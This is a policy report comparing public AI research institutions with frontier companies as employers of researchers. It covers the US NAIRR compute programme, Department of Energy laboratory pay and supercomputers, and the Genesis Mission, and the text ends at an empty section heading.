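# Public AI research institutions as employers of researchers outside industry

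## What public institutions offer researchers, and what companies offer

A public AI research institution is a mainly government-funded body that employs AI researchers, adds to their pay or gives them computing resources. Several of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories grew out of the atomic programme of the Second World War, while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, dates from 2023.

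Companies build nearly all the leading AI models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies made 87 of them and universities made one; most of the rest were joint work. Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models. They employ many of the people who know these models best, and they decide which findings those employees can publish. An independent researcher is someone whose salary and permission to publish do not depend on a company that builds AI models. AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, needs independent researchers to check companies' accounts of their own products.

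### Four arrangements

Governments support independent researchers in four main ways. The most limited is a grant of compute, the computing power that researchers use to train, run and study AI models. A professor who wins time from the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) remains employed by her university, which still sets her salary, and she publishes as any other professor does. If a company offers her a job, any counteroffer has to come from the university, because the programme cannot hire her.

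A research chair uses public money to support the researcher as well as the research. In a scheme such as the Canada CIFAR (Canadian Institute for Advanced Research) AI Chairs, the university remains the legal employer and negotiates the base salary, while a separate fund supplements the salary or pays for students and equipment. Academic freedom covers what the chairholder publishes.

Most of the Department of Energy's laboratories follow a third model. The government owns the site and funds the laboratory, but a university, a company or a partnership of the two runs it under contract and employs the staff, who are therefore not civil servants. The operator can set salaries outside the federal pay scale, within limits the department will reimburse. Scientists publish in ordinary journals after the laboratory checks their manuscripts for classified or export-controlled material.

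In a civil-service job, the government is the employer. Staff of UK AISI work for a ministry, and staff of the US federal testing centre work for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency. Officials decide what the institution publishes and when. This arrangement gives a government the most say over a researcher's work. It can order staff to test a new model next month, which it cannot do with a professor who holds a chair or a compute grant. But the government also has the least flexibility on pay, because official pay scales apply, with whatever exceptions the rules or the finance ministry allow.

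### What companies pay

OpenAI and Anthropic print salary ranges in their job notices, as California law requires. OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026), a March notice for a group of early-career researchers, gives a base salary of $295,000. OpenAI lists $250,000 to $445,000 for a researcher in alignment oversight (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and $295,000 to $445,000 for a post on AI that helps to improve AI. Salaries on its team for what it calls "personal AGI" go up to $555,000.

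Anthropic's ranges are wider. An earlier notice for alignment research gave base pay of $315,000 to $340,000, but two others, copied on job boards, go much higher: $350,000 to $850,000 for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and $320,000 to $850,000 for a scientist on the team that looks for emerging risks. Ranges that broad presumably cover several levels of seniority, so the upper figure doesn't show what a typical recruit gets. Several of these are safety posts, and their pay is in line with the rest, so a public institute can't count on hiring safety researchers for less than other AI researchers.

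These salaries exclude equity, the shares or share options that a company gives its staff. Both companies promise equity, but neither states the amount in its notices. Its value depends on the size of the grant and the share price when the employee can sell, so outsiders mostly cannot tell how far total pay exceeds the posted salary.

The offers that made headlines in 2025, in articles such as Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), belong in a separate category. In June of that year, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A government institute can learn little from a rival's account of offers to a few people about what companies pay an ordinary research scientist.

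Tax and payroll data give a steadier but older picture of the top of the market. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 US-based AI researchers to census records of their jobs and earnings. Between 2001 and 2021, the threshold for the best-paid 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. The industry figure includes vested shares and exercised options, but no later gains on them, and the series ends before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

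Another figure from the same study is more useful for people below that level. Researchers who left a university for industry between 2004 and 2018 were earning 63% more three years later than comparable researchers who had moved between universities. Among scientists of all fields, the premium was 23%.

### What universities pay

The yearly Taulbee survey of computing departments is the usual measure of academic pay in North America. The figures below come from the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries* and cover computer science departments. They show salaries in force on 10 July 2025, according to the association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*.

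| Post | US median (nine months) | US 90th percentile (nine months) | Canadian median (twelve months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral researcher | $67,000 | $80,189 | – |
| Assistant professor | $131,115 | $156,617 | C$141,263 |
| Associate professor | $149,579 | $183,910 | C$188,957 |
| Full professor | $205,116 | $275,176 | C$252,500 |

US universities pay professors for nine months of the year, and many professors draw another two or three months' salary from research grants. At the same rate for twelve months, the median full professor would earn about $273,000. The salary in OpenAI's early-career notice is more than $20,000 higher, before equity. New assistant professors, who are closer in age to early-career hires, started on a median of $128,000 for nine months, or about $171,000 over twelve.

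The Canadian medians come from only six departments. The full professor median of C$252,500 was worth about US$185,000 at the July 2025 exchange rate, and it already covers twelve months, so there is no summer salary to add. The survey has no comparable median for the UK. Most British universities pay lecturers on a common pay spine, which employers negotiate nationally with the unions, and set professors' salaries individually above it.

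Researchers at public institutions also have to raise money, because students, machines and summer pay depend on grants. In the US, these have become harder to win. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year, although its total funding held steady, and that the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

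### The gap in compute

University recruits now ask about computing power as well as pay. EDUCAUSE Review's *The Best AI Researcher in the World Isn't Coming to Your Campus* (2026), an article for university technology managers, describes a candidate who asks what computing power the campus has, and the awkward pause that follows.

It is hard to establish how much computing power academics have, because authors often leave it out of their papers. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language technology and recorded the largest set of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) reported in each. The median set for 2025 had a theoretical peak of 1,248 trillion operations a second, equal to four Nvidia A100 chips. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a number of GPUs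 had used nine or more. About half the papers gave no usable figure. The median for universities alone is probably lower, because the sample includes company authors, who reported bigger machines.

In a 2024 survey of academics that Allen and Taufer cite, the typical respondent also had four GPUs, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers. The chips have improved a good deal since 2020, when Chen and colleagues' median was 91 trillion operations a second, but most groups still have only a few.

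A rough calculation shows how far this is from a frontier training run. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, surveyed 229 first authors of papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, and found that the median project lasted 123 days. Suppose a group runs four A100s day and night for all of that time, at 40% of their theoretical speed, which is a good rate in practice. The total is

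4 × (312 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (123 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 5.3 × 10²¹ operations.

The company figure for this comparison dates from 2024 because frontier companies have become secretive. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training data size or training time for several of their largest models. Meta did report that training Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7,000 times as many operations as the academic project used, and the group with four A100s would need about 2,400 years to perform them.

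The gap has surely widened since. Allen and Taufer estimate that the training compute of notable models doubles roughly every five months. If that pace has held, a training run of similar standing at the end of 2026 would take about fifty times the compute Llama did, and the ratio would be in the hundreds of thousands. Both figures are extrapolations. The one recent count of a frontier company's chips comes from a weak source, a job board's company profile beside Anthropic's *Staff Research Engineer* notice. It lists 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, available through a lease of SpaceX's Colossus data centre. A company divides its chips among many tasks, so this count doesn't show how many a single training run uses.

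Universities are falling further behind the national laboratories and industry in the computing capacity they own. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), which compares high-performance computing at some fifty leading universities with that of other sectors, finds that university capacity is growing by about 18% a year, against 43% for the national laboratories and 78% for industry. This gap explains the interest in compute grants and in laboratories that already own large machines.

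A researcher with four GPUs can still do valuable work. Chen and colleagues found that, from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most computing power accounted for 84% to 90% of all the computing power reported but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Having ten times the hardware was associated with a citation rank just 3.5 percentile points higher. When CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, surveyed more than four hundred AI researchers some years ago, more of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success.

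The shortage does affect which questions researchers can take up. In Hao and colleagues' sample, only papers on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, used significantly more GPUs than the rest, and they made up 13% of the sample. Most of the others adapted or examined an existing model, most often Meta's Llama. A good deal of safety research can be done that way, but it leaves outsiders dependent on what companies release. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without their training code, which makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's safety claims.

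### Where AI researchers work

The latest figures for established researchers are several years old. Akcigit and colleagues found that 68% of US AI researchers worked in industry in 2019, up from 48% in 2001. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, document a similar shift towards the top technology firms among 150,000 computer scientists between 2005 and 2020. Akcigit and colleagues counted every employer other than a college, university or similar school as industry. This may include contractor-run national laboratories, so the true share working for companies is somewhat below 68%.

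Stanford HAI reports that, of the new PhDs who specialised in AI and graduated in the US or Canada in 2024, 62.75% (288 people) went into industry, 31.59% (145 people) into academia and 1.96% (only nine people) into government.

The trend is less one-sided than talk of a brain drain suggests. The number of new AI PhDs going into industry barely changed, from 280 in 2022 to 288 in 2024, while the number going to academia rose from 79 to 145. It is doubtful that this will last. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* covers PhDs in all of computing, and among the departments that reported every year, industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Across all US departments that answered in 2025, 44 of the 1,515 PhDs whose destination was known, or 2.9%, went into government.

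Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after leaving a university for industry, researchers were publishing 64% fewer papers a year than those who had moved within academia, relative to the year before the move. Their patents had increased about sixfold. Public posts might therefore keep some knowledge in the open, though a civil servant who tests unreleased models under a confidentiality agreement may also publish little.

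Can public institutions keep researchers when a company will pay a beginner more than the median full professor earns? If they can, what do those researchers contribute to AI safety that they would not have contributed at a company?

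## The US National AI Research Resource: computing time without a job

The NAIRR gives researchers and teachers free use of computers, data and AI models. It does not pay salaries, so it can help keep a professor at her university only if a lack of computing power is one of her reasons to leave.

### From a $2.6 billion plan to a $35 million centre

Congress called for a plan for the resource in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic computer science, and the White House science office then appointed twelve experts from government, universities and private organisations to the NAIRR Task Force. *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the task force's report, put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years.

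The task force wanted $750 million of new resources, mainly computing, every two years, or $2.25 billion over six years. It also allowed $55 million to $65 million a year for an organisation to run the service and $5 million a year for outside evaluation, which together would cost $360 million to $420 million over the same period. That brings the total to between $2.61 billion and $2.67 billion, close to the overall estimate. According to HPCwire, one of the ratios behind that estimate was about $53 million of advanced computing for every 1,000 users.

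The task force also suggested a pilot so that researchers could start sooner. NSF opened one in January 2024, following President Biden's executive order on AI. Fourteen other federal agencies and 28 companies, non-profits and foundations joined it, according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), NSF's call for bids to run a longer-lasting version. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* reports that NSF kept the pilot going after President Trump revoked Biden's order. The new administration backed a lean successor in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The pilot had been due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*.

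On 1 September 2026 NSF announced the successor, the NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as partner, and the award is worth $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). That is $7 million a year, between a ninth and an eighth of what the task force estimated it would cost to run the service. The comparison is slightly unfair to NSF, because separately funded teams still do much of the pilot's day-to-day work and the centre will take it over gradually.

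The bigger difference is that nobody has funded anything like the $2.25 billion the task force proposed, at $750 million every two years. NSF will not let the centre spend its award on research, on buying or running the machines that researchers use, or on competitions to choose new ones. The centre will build a single web portal, train and support users, and coordinate the federal agencies, supercomputing centres already funded by NSF, and private donors that supply the computing power. In August 2026, NSF announced a separate $100 million programme of regional AI computing hubs.

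The UK has approached the same problem by buying machines. Its AI Research Resource began with £250 million, mainly for two supercomputers, and the government has since pledged more than £1 billion to expand it, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026).

### The bill to make it permanent

Congress has not yet passed a law establishing the NAIRR. The CREATE AI Act would require NSF to establish the resource within a year of enactment. The House Science Committee approved an earlier version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it never became law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced the current House bill in March 2025. On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to send an amended version to the full House.

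Progress since then has been slow. LegiScan's running record of the House bill, *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), showed no further action by early September. Four senators had introduced a companion bill on 29 April, and BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists it as in committee. When NSF announced the Operations Center, MeriTalk still described the NAIRR as lacking permanent status.

Few people in Congress seem to oppose the idea. FedScoop quotes Senator Todd Young on competition with China and Senator Cory Booker on the danger that a few large companies will shape AI research alone. The bill's supporters also include two technology trade groups, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Business Software Alliance.

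According to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025), the NAIRR had neither full authorisation nor full funding in mid-2025. The CREATE AI Act would fully authorise the programme and make it harder for a future administration to drop it. The Act would not pay for any computers, because Congress funds programmes through separate laws, usually year by year.

### How a researcher gets computing time

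The steps below follow the guide *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, January 2026). The Operations Center may change these steps as it takes over.

An applicant must work in the US for an eligible organisation, such as a university, a non-profit or a federal laboratory. Some start-ups and small businesses with federal grants also qualify. The project must involve AI. Non-citizens can use most of the machines.

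A newcomer usually does best to begin with a start-up project. She requests one resource for up to three months on a short form and hears back within two weeks. She then runs a small version of the experiment and times it, because the full application depends on that measurement.

The full application is three pages long. The applicant explains the scientific goal, calculates how much computing the work needs, requests any technical help, and lists the team and its experience. Applicants often mistakenly write a grant proposal instead. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) warn them to show their arithmetic, because reviewers are in effect marking a maths problem.

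At least two reviewers read each application, in roughly monthly rounds. They consider how well the project fits the programme's priorities, whether the method is feasible, and whether the team needs the resource and can start immediately. A committee with a representative from every supplier then matches successful projects to machines, and may reduce or change the applicant's request. Applicants get an answer within three months, and successful ones wait another one to three weeks for an account. They then have up to twelve months to use the allocation. In return, they file short progress reports and make their results public.

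The researcher receives a set amount of a particular resource. This may be GPU-hours on a named supercomputer (one GPU-hour is one chip for one hour), with storage and user support. It may instead be credit with a cloud company, or for queries to a closed model such as OpenAI's, whose inner workings the company does not disclose. The researcher receives no cash for students, equipment or summer pay.

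The table gives some of the main contributions, from the list that NSF keeps and the hardware list in Dahan and colleagues' guide.

| Supplier | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Supercomputing centres with NSF funding | Time on machines such as DeltaAI in Illinois (456 H100 chips) and Vista in Texas (608 Grace Hopper chips) |
| Department of Energy | Time on supercomputers and on testbeds of unusual AI chips |
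| NVIDIA | $30 million of support, including $24 million of cloud computing |
| Microsoft | $20 million of cloud credits |
| Voltage Park, a cloud company | One million GPU-hours |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million of credits for work on safety, evaluation and social effects; up to $250,000 for historically Black and minority-serving colleges |
| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model for ten researchers on climate projects |

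The private gifts that NSF values in dollars total about $57 million, excluding contributions in kind such as Voltage Park's. That is less than a tenth of what the task force wanted the government to invest every two years. The guide lists 1,360 H100-generation chips in public machines, spread across five centres that also serve other users. Meta used more than ten times as many to train Llama 3.1 405B.

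### What an allocation can do

By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. Bruch's figure of about 900 includes educators. The odds of approval look better than for an NSF grant, though a NAIRR award is worth much less. Slides from the NAIRR Pilot list more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by the spring of 2025. Even if every outstanding request later failed, over half would have been approved, compared with 19% of NSF grant applications that year.

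The effect of an allocation depends on its size, and the figures for that are patchy. CSET estimated that projects early in the pilot had about 3.3 million hours to share, counted partly in GPUs and partly in nodes (servers that usually hold several GPUs). That averages some 9,400 hours for each of the 350 projects, but the average is crude because the pool grew as donors joined and large projects probably take much of it. A typical academic project on four GPUs would use at most about 11,800 GPU-hours. By these figures, an average award would nearly double the computing time such a group has.

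Some awards are larger, and a 2024 version of NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets no upper limit on requests. The largest block earmarked for one effort on NSF's list is 100,000 GPU-hours, which the non-profit EleutherAI pledged towards a large model for science. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* mentions 5,000 hours on a Texas machine for David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

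A request that Michael and Middelkoop hold up as a model for applicants asks for 50,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips or similar. With A100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed, that comes to

50,000 × 3,600 seconds × (312 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10²² operations.

Two rules of thumb turn this into a model size. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model in 2022 suggested that a training budget goes furthest with about 20 tokens for every parameter. Putting D = 20N gives

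120 × N² ≈ 2.2 × 10²², so N ≈ 14 billion parameters and D ≈ 270 billion tokens.

A model with 14 billion parameters is worth studying, but training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 1,700 times as many operations. Doubling the allocation to match EleutherAI's 100,000 hours would raise the size only to about 19 billion parameters, because a larger model also needs more text. According to CSET, all the computing time allocated in the early pilot would probably have been enough to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, once, but it would not have been enough to train GPT-4.

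In practice nobody would risk a whole allocation on one training run. The model request divides its hours among 200 runs of 250 GPU-hours each, and by the same rules each run could train a model of about one billion parameters. Researchers can learn a lot from many small models that differ in one respect at a time.

A team can do much more with the allocation if it works on a model that has already been trained. An open model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, so it fits on eight A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory each. The 50,000 GPU-hours would run those eight chips for about 260 days, which the team could spend studying the model's internals, modifying it or trying to break its safeguards. The NAIRR is therefore a decent resource for safety researchers who want to examine models of moderate size, but not for those who want to train a frontier model to see how its dangerous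 abilities develop.

### The safety projects

The NAIRR Pilot's first round of applications, which closed on 1 March 2024, gave priority to what NSF called safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with health, the environment and education second. The pilot asked applicants for work on testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret, resisting adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail) and finding ways to ensure that models meet safety guarantees.

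The 35 projects that won computing time in that round were more varied than the call implied. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) mentions work on language-model safety and security, privacy, permafrost mapping and identifying farm pests. Since then the emphasis has moved towards science and industry. By September 2025 the programme listed six priorities, one of which combined "interpretability, security and trust" with scientific discovery, and the list no longer included the word "safety".

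Two projects illustrate the safety work. Doctoral students at the University of Utah have used DeltaAI to test whether compressed language models remain accurate, robust and trustworthy. Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the results of a safety test on the full model may not hold for the smaller version that people use. NSF describes the study as a first step and reports no findings from it. In the first round, a team won time on the Energy Department's testbed at Argonne to advance trustworthy AI for science, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects*. That announcement predates the work, so it includes no results.

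The third project has produced Hubble, an open tool for studying how language models memorise their training data. The NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* page has featured it. Memorisation is a privacy risk because a model that has stored someone's personal details may repeat them to a stranger. It is also hard to study from outside a company because the researcher needs to know exactly what data the model was trained on.

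This is limited evidence for judging what the NAIRR has done for safety. Recipients have to publish, so their papers may well contain more findings. But NSF's announcements count projects, states and students, and those totals don't measure whether the NAIRR has made AI safer.

### Gifts from the companies under study

NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI have a commercial interest in what researchers say about AI. A critic could reasonably object that a programme that relies on gifts from these companies cannot make researchers independent of them.

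The donors do have some influence, because they decide what to give and, in some cases, for which subjects. Anthropic's gift went to climate research, which has little to do with whether its own model is safe. OpenAI's was for safety and evaluation, which is more useful here, but it was small. One of Michael and Middelkoop's sample requests asks for $16,000 of OpenAI credits to serve a public data website for a year. At that rate, $1 million would cover about sixty projects. Company staff also sit on the committee that matches projects to resources, so they may learn what a researcher plans to do with their product.

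Donors can also stop giving. Dahan and colleagues list the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause" in January 2026, as they had been in September 2025. NVIDIA's cloud accounted for $24 million of its $30 million pledge. The guide gives no reason, and the companies may have delivered what they promised, but either way a pause could disrupt a researcher's long project.

Most concerns about donors' influence over researchers have a good answer. No donor employs the researcher, and the programme's rules require her to share her results openly, whatever they show. If she applies only for government-funded machines, she can ask the programme to hide her proposal from the private partners. All 35 first-round projects ran on systems that NSF or the Department of Energy funds. Those systems contain many NVIDIA chips, but a centre that has bought its chips does not need NVIDIA's goodwill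 to keep them running.

The reply is weaker for work on closed models. No public supercomputer holds a copy of GPT-6 or Claude, so outside researchers need the company's permission to test these models, whether or not the company donates the access. Public money could at least free them from relying on donations. A hundred projects at $16,000 each would cost $1.6 million a year, which is a small sum for a government but nearly a quarter of the Operations Center's annual budget.

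### Does it keep anyone in academia?

The programme's published record contains no evidence that anyone has stayed at a university because of the NAIRR. NSF's figures do not cover recipients' later jobs. Allen and Taufer, reviewing access to academic computing in November 2026, examine who gets to use such resources but not where users work afterwards. Retention was never an explicit aim. The task force set four measurable goals: innovation, a more diverse workforce, greater capacity and trustworthy AI. NSF also wants to expand the AI workforce, and a student who trains on DeltaAI and then joins Google counts towards that goal as much as one who becomes a professor.

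The resource may still keep some researchers in academia. This seems most likely for those who would rather stay and whose work needs somewhat more computing than their departments can offer. Allen and Taufer report that, between 2014 and 2023, the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users of the national academic computing resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. This concentration is a problem for anyone who wants to widen access, but it may help retention, since companies presumably do much of their recruiting at the same universities.

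Allocations last twelve months, up from six in the first call, but a US doctorate takes around five years, and a professor cannot promise a new student computing time she has not yet been awarded. The NAIRR also does not protect the funding that pays the student. Starting in April 2025, NSF cancelled many existing grants, including some for research on AI and deepfake detection, according to Government Executive. A group that lost its grant could still have had its GPU-hours but no money to pay the researchers who were going to use them.

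Closer ties with companies could even draw researchers into industry. The pilot now offers "deep partnerships", in which a research team collaborates directly with a private supplier, and Microsoft's contribution includes the chance to work with its scientists. These collaborations may be good for the research, but they also give companies a convenient way to identify researchers they would like to hire.

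NSF could find out fairly easily how the programme affects retention. The pilot has approved some applicants and turned down others, and many of them must have been of similar merit. Comparing where people just above and just below the approval cutoff were working three years later would give a fair estimate of the effect. The Operations Center has to draw up measures of success for the NAIRR and could include this one, but such studies cost money. The task force had set aside $5 million a year for outside evaluation, which is more than two-thirds of the centre's total current funding.

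## The US Department of Energy laboratories

Researchers who want a US government salary as well as computing time can apply to the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The laboratories run several of the world's fastest supercomputers, and three of the laboratories maintain the country's nuclear weapons designs. Since November 2025 the laboratories have also been central to the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme to speed up science with AI.

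### Who employs the staff

Contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories for the government. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, whose federal staff are civil servants. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A company set up by the University of Chicago runs Argonne, near Chicago, and a partnership of the University of Tennessee and the research organisation Battelle runs Oak Ridge. Lawrence Livermore National Security (LLNS), a company whose partners include the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel, runs Livermore.

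Each contractor sets salaries largely according to what other employers pay for similar work. The department reimburses the cost, reviews the contractor's pay system and approves the yearly budget for raises. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's annual report (2026) describes panels of outside experts and LLNS board members that give the department an independent assessment of the technical workforce's quality.

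Contractor staff are not civil servants, so the recent cuts to the federal workforce did not apply to them directly. The department's own workforce has shrunk by 17% since President Trump took office in January 2025, compared with about 10% for all federal civilian staff, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). But the laboratories also depend on the federal budget, and a contractor that loses its funding has to lay people off.

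### What the laboratories pay

The table gives salary ranges from five job notices. Three date from 2026: Argonne National Laboratory's *Staff Scientist*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Research Scientist* and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *AI Research Software Engineer*. The other two are 2025 notices copied on job boards, one from Lawrence Livermore and the other Lawrence Berkeley's *Machine Learning Engineer*.

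| Laboratory | Post | Salary range (twelve months) |
|---|---|---|
| Argonne | Staff scientist, AI for science | $94,486–$147,399 |
| Berkeley | AI research software engineer | $117,132–$197,676 |
| Berkeley | Machine learning engineer, two levels | $136,440–$262,224 |
| Livermore | Research scientist in machine learning, two levels | $146,340–$222,564 |
| Livermore | Senior machine learning post | $202,500–$256,824 |

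The upper figures slightly overstate what Berkeley pays. The laboratory rarely offers a salary near the top of a range and expects to pay the software engineer no more than about $161,000.

The $295,000 base salary in OpenAI's early-career notice, not counting any equity, is twice the top of Argonne's range and $38,000 above the maximum for Livermore's senior post. Laboratory pay is closer to university pay. A new assistant professor of computer science in the US earns about $171,000 at a twelve-month rate, which is more than Argonne offers but well within Livermore's range. Housing costs must explain some of the difference between laboratories, since Livermore and Berkeley are both in the San Francisco Bay Area.

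The Argonne post is the closest of the five to work at a frontier company. It involves post-training, the stage at which developers adapt a model that has already learned from a large body of data, including reinforcement learning and alignment techniques. OpenAI and Anthropic also recruit for these skills. Argonne offers researchers who have them the chance to publish in leading journals and work on some of the largest public supercomputers.

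The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, interviewed current and former staff of seven laboratories. Many said the laboratories pay better than the government and offer more security and free time than industry. But changes in how laboratories negotiate with the contractors that operate them have weakened pensions, which used to reward people for staying. Other benefits vary by contractor. Some laboratories help with housing or the care of relatives, and some offer entrepreneurial leave, which lets staff try working at a private company with the option of returning. Congress authorised such leave in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, but the laboratories apply it inconsistently.

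Recruiters also have fewer people to choose from at the weapons laboratories. The research scientist job at Livermore requires a Q clearance, the department's highest level, and only US citizens can get one. That rules out many of the foreign researchers who train in American AI departments. The laboratory also tests new recruits for drugs, including marijuana, and bans personal phones from some buildings.

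### Computing power

Laboratory staff work close to machines that no university could afford. Oak Ridge's Frontier has about 37,600 AMD GPUs, each with a theoretical peak of 383 trillion operations a second in the number format that AI training commonly uses. If the whole machine ran at 40% of that speed, which is generous for a job this size, it would perform

37,632 × (383 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

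At that rate, Frontier could train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in about 76 days. If a frontier training run at the end of 2026 takes about fifty times as much computing, it would occupy the machine for more than ten years.

The department divides most of the time on Frontier and on Argonne's Aurora among projects through yearly competitions. The largest, INCITE, awards up to 60% of the time, and university and company researchers can enter it on the same terms as laboratory staff. Each computing centre keeps a smaller share for its director to allocate, often for preparatory work. Staff at the centre have an advantage because developing software for the machine is part of their job. For example, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's job notice *Senior Research Scientist, HPC and AI* (2026) advertises a post in the group that works alongside Frontier, with duties that include training AI systems that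 plan and act.

Berkeley's computing centre serves more than 10,000 researchers, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *HPC Scientific Support Engineer*. Its current machine, Perlmutter, has about 7,000 A100 chips, fewer than one per user, though users don't all run jobs at once. The centre is preparing for a successor, Doudna, with more than ten times Perlmutter's performance, and has advertised posts for this work, including Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *NESAP for Machine Learning Postdoctoral Fellow*.

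Unlike even a well-equipped university, the weapons laboratories can let their researchers use a company's closed model with data that they could never send to the company's own servers. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, on a classified network. Los Alamos shares Venado with the two other weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia.

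### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). It directs the department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in one system, the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers are to use the platform to train foundation models for particular sciences and build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

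Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, directs the mission. In a letter from the Department of Energy (2025) on the day of the order, he told laboratory staff that the national goal was to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, and that the laboratories were to do it in half that time. He warned that the urgency would "feel deeply uncomfortable". The department has since organised laboratory experts into teams for data, infrastructure, models, the scientific challenges and partnerships with companies. For an AI researcher, the mission therefore means building tools that other scientists will use, on a tight schedule and often with a company involved.

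Little of the money pledged to the Genesis Mission is new cash for the laboratories. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar help (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 fiscal year, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate committee's draft would allow up to $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. The laboratories are operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. An earlier law provided $150 million through 2026 for the laboratories to develop AI models with industry (CSIS, *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*).

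Reports also differ on what the $5 billion covers. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) describes it as money for 278 projects. But *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) links the 278 initial awards to a $293 million call for proposals. If that is right, the average award is at most about $1.05 million, enough for a small team for a year or two. Some scientists suspect that the mission is taking money from other research. Gil disputed reports of this in an interview, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

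Eleven technology companies made $2.4 billion of the industry pledges. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google are also contributing. Together the eleven have pledged about five times what the Senate committee would allow, but companies give computing credits and software, which cost them less than the stated value. Large teams had to include a private partner to apply for the $293 million, and the winning teams included more companies than universities or laboratories.

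In his letter, Gil explains the heavy reliance on industry by noting that public supercomputers have cost billions of dollars, while companies are now building AI supercomputers that cost tens of billions. The laboratories still need their own machines, and Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* reports that in June 2026 Gil called for a new generation of AI supercomputers.

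### What the department heard about recruiting

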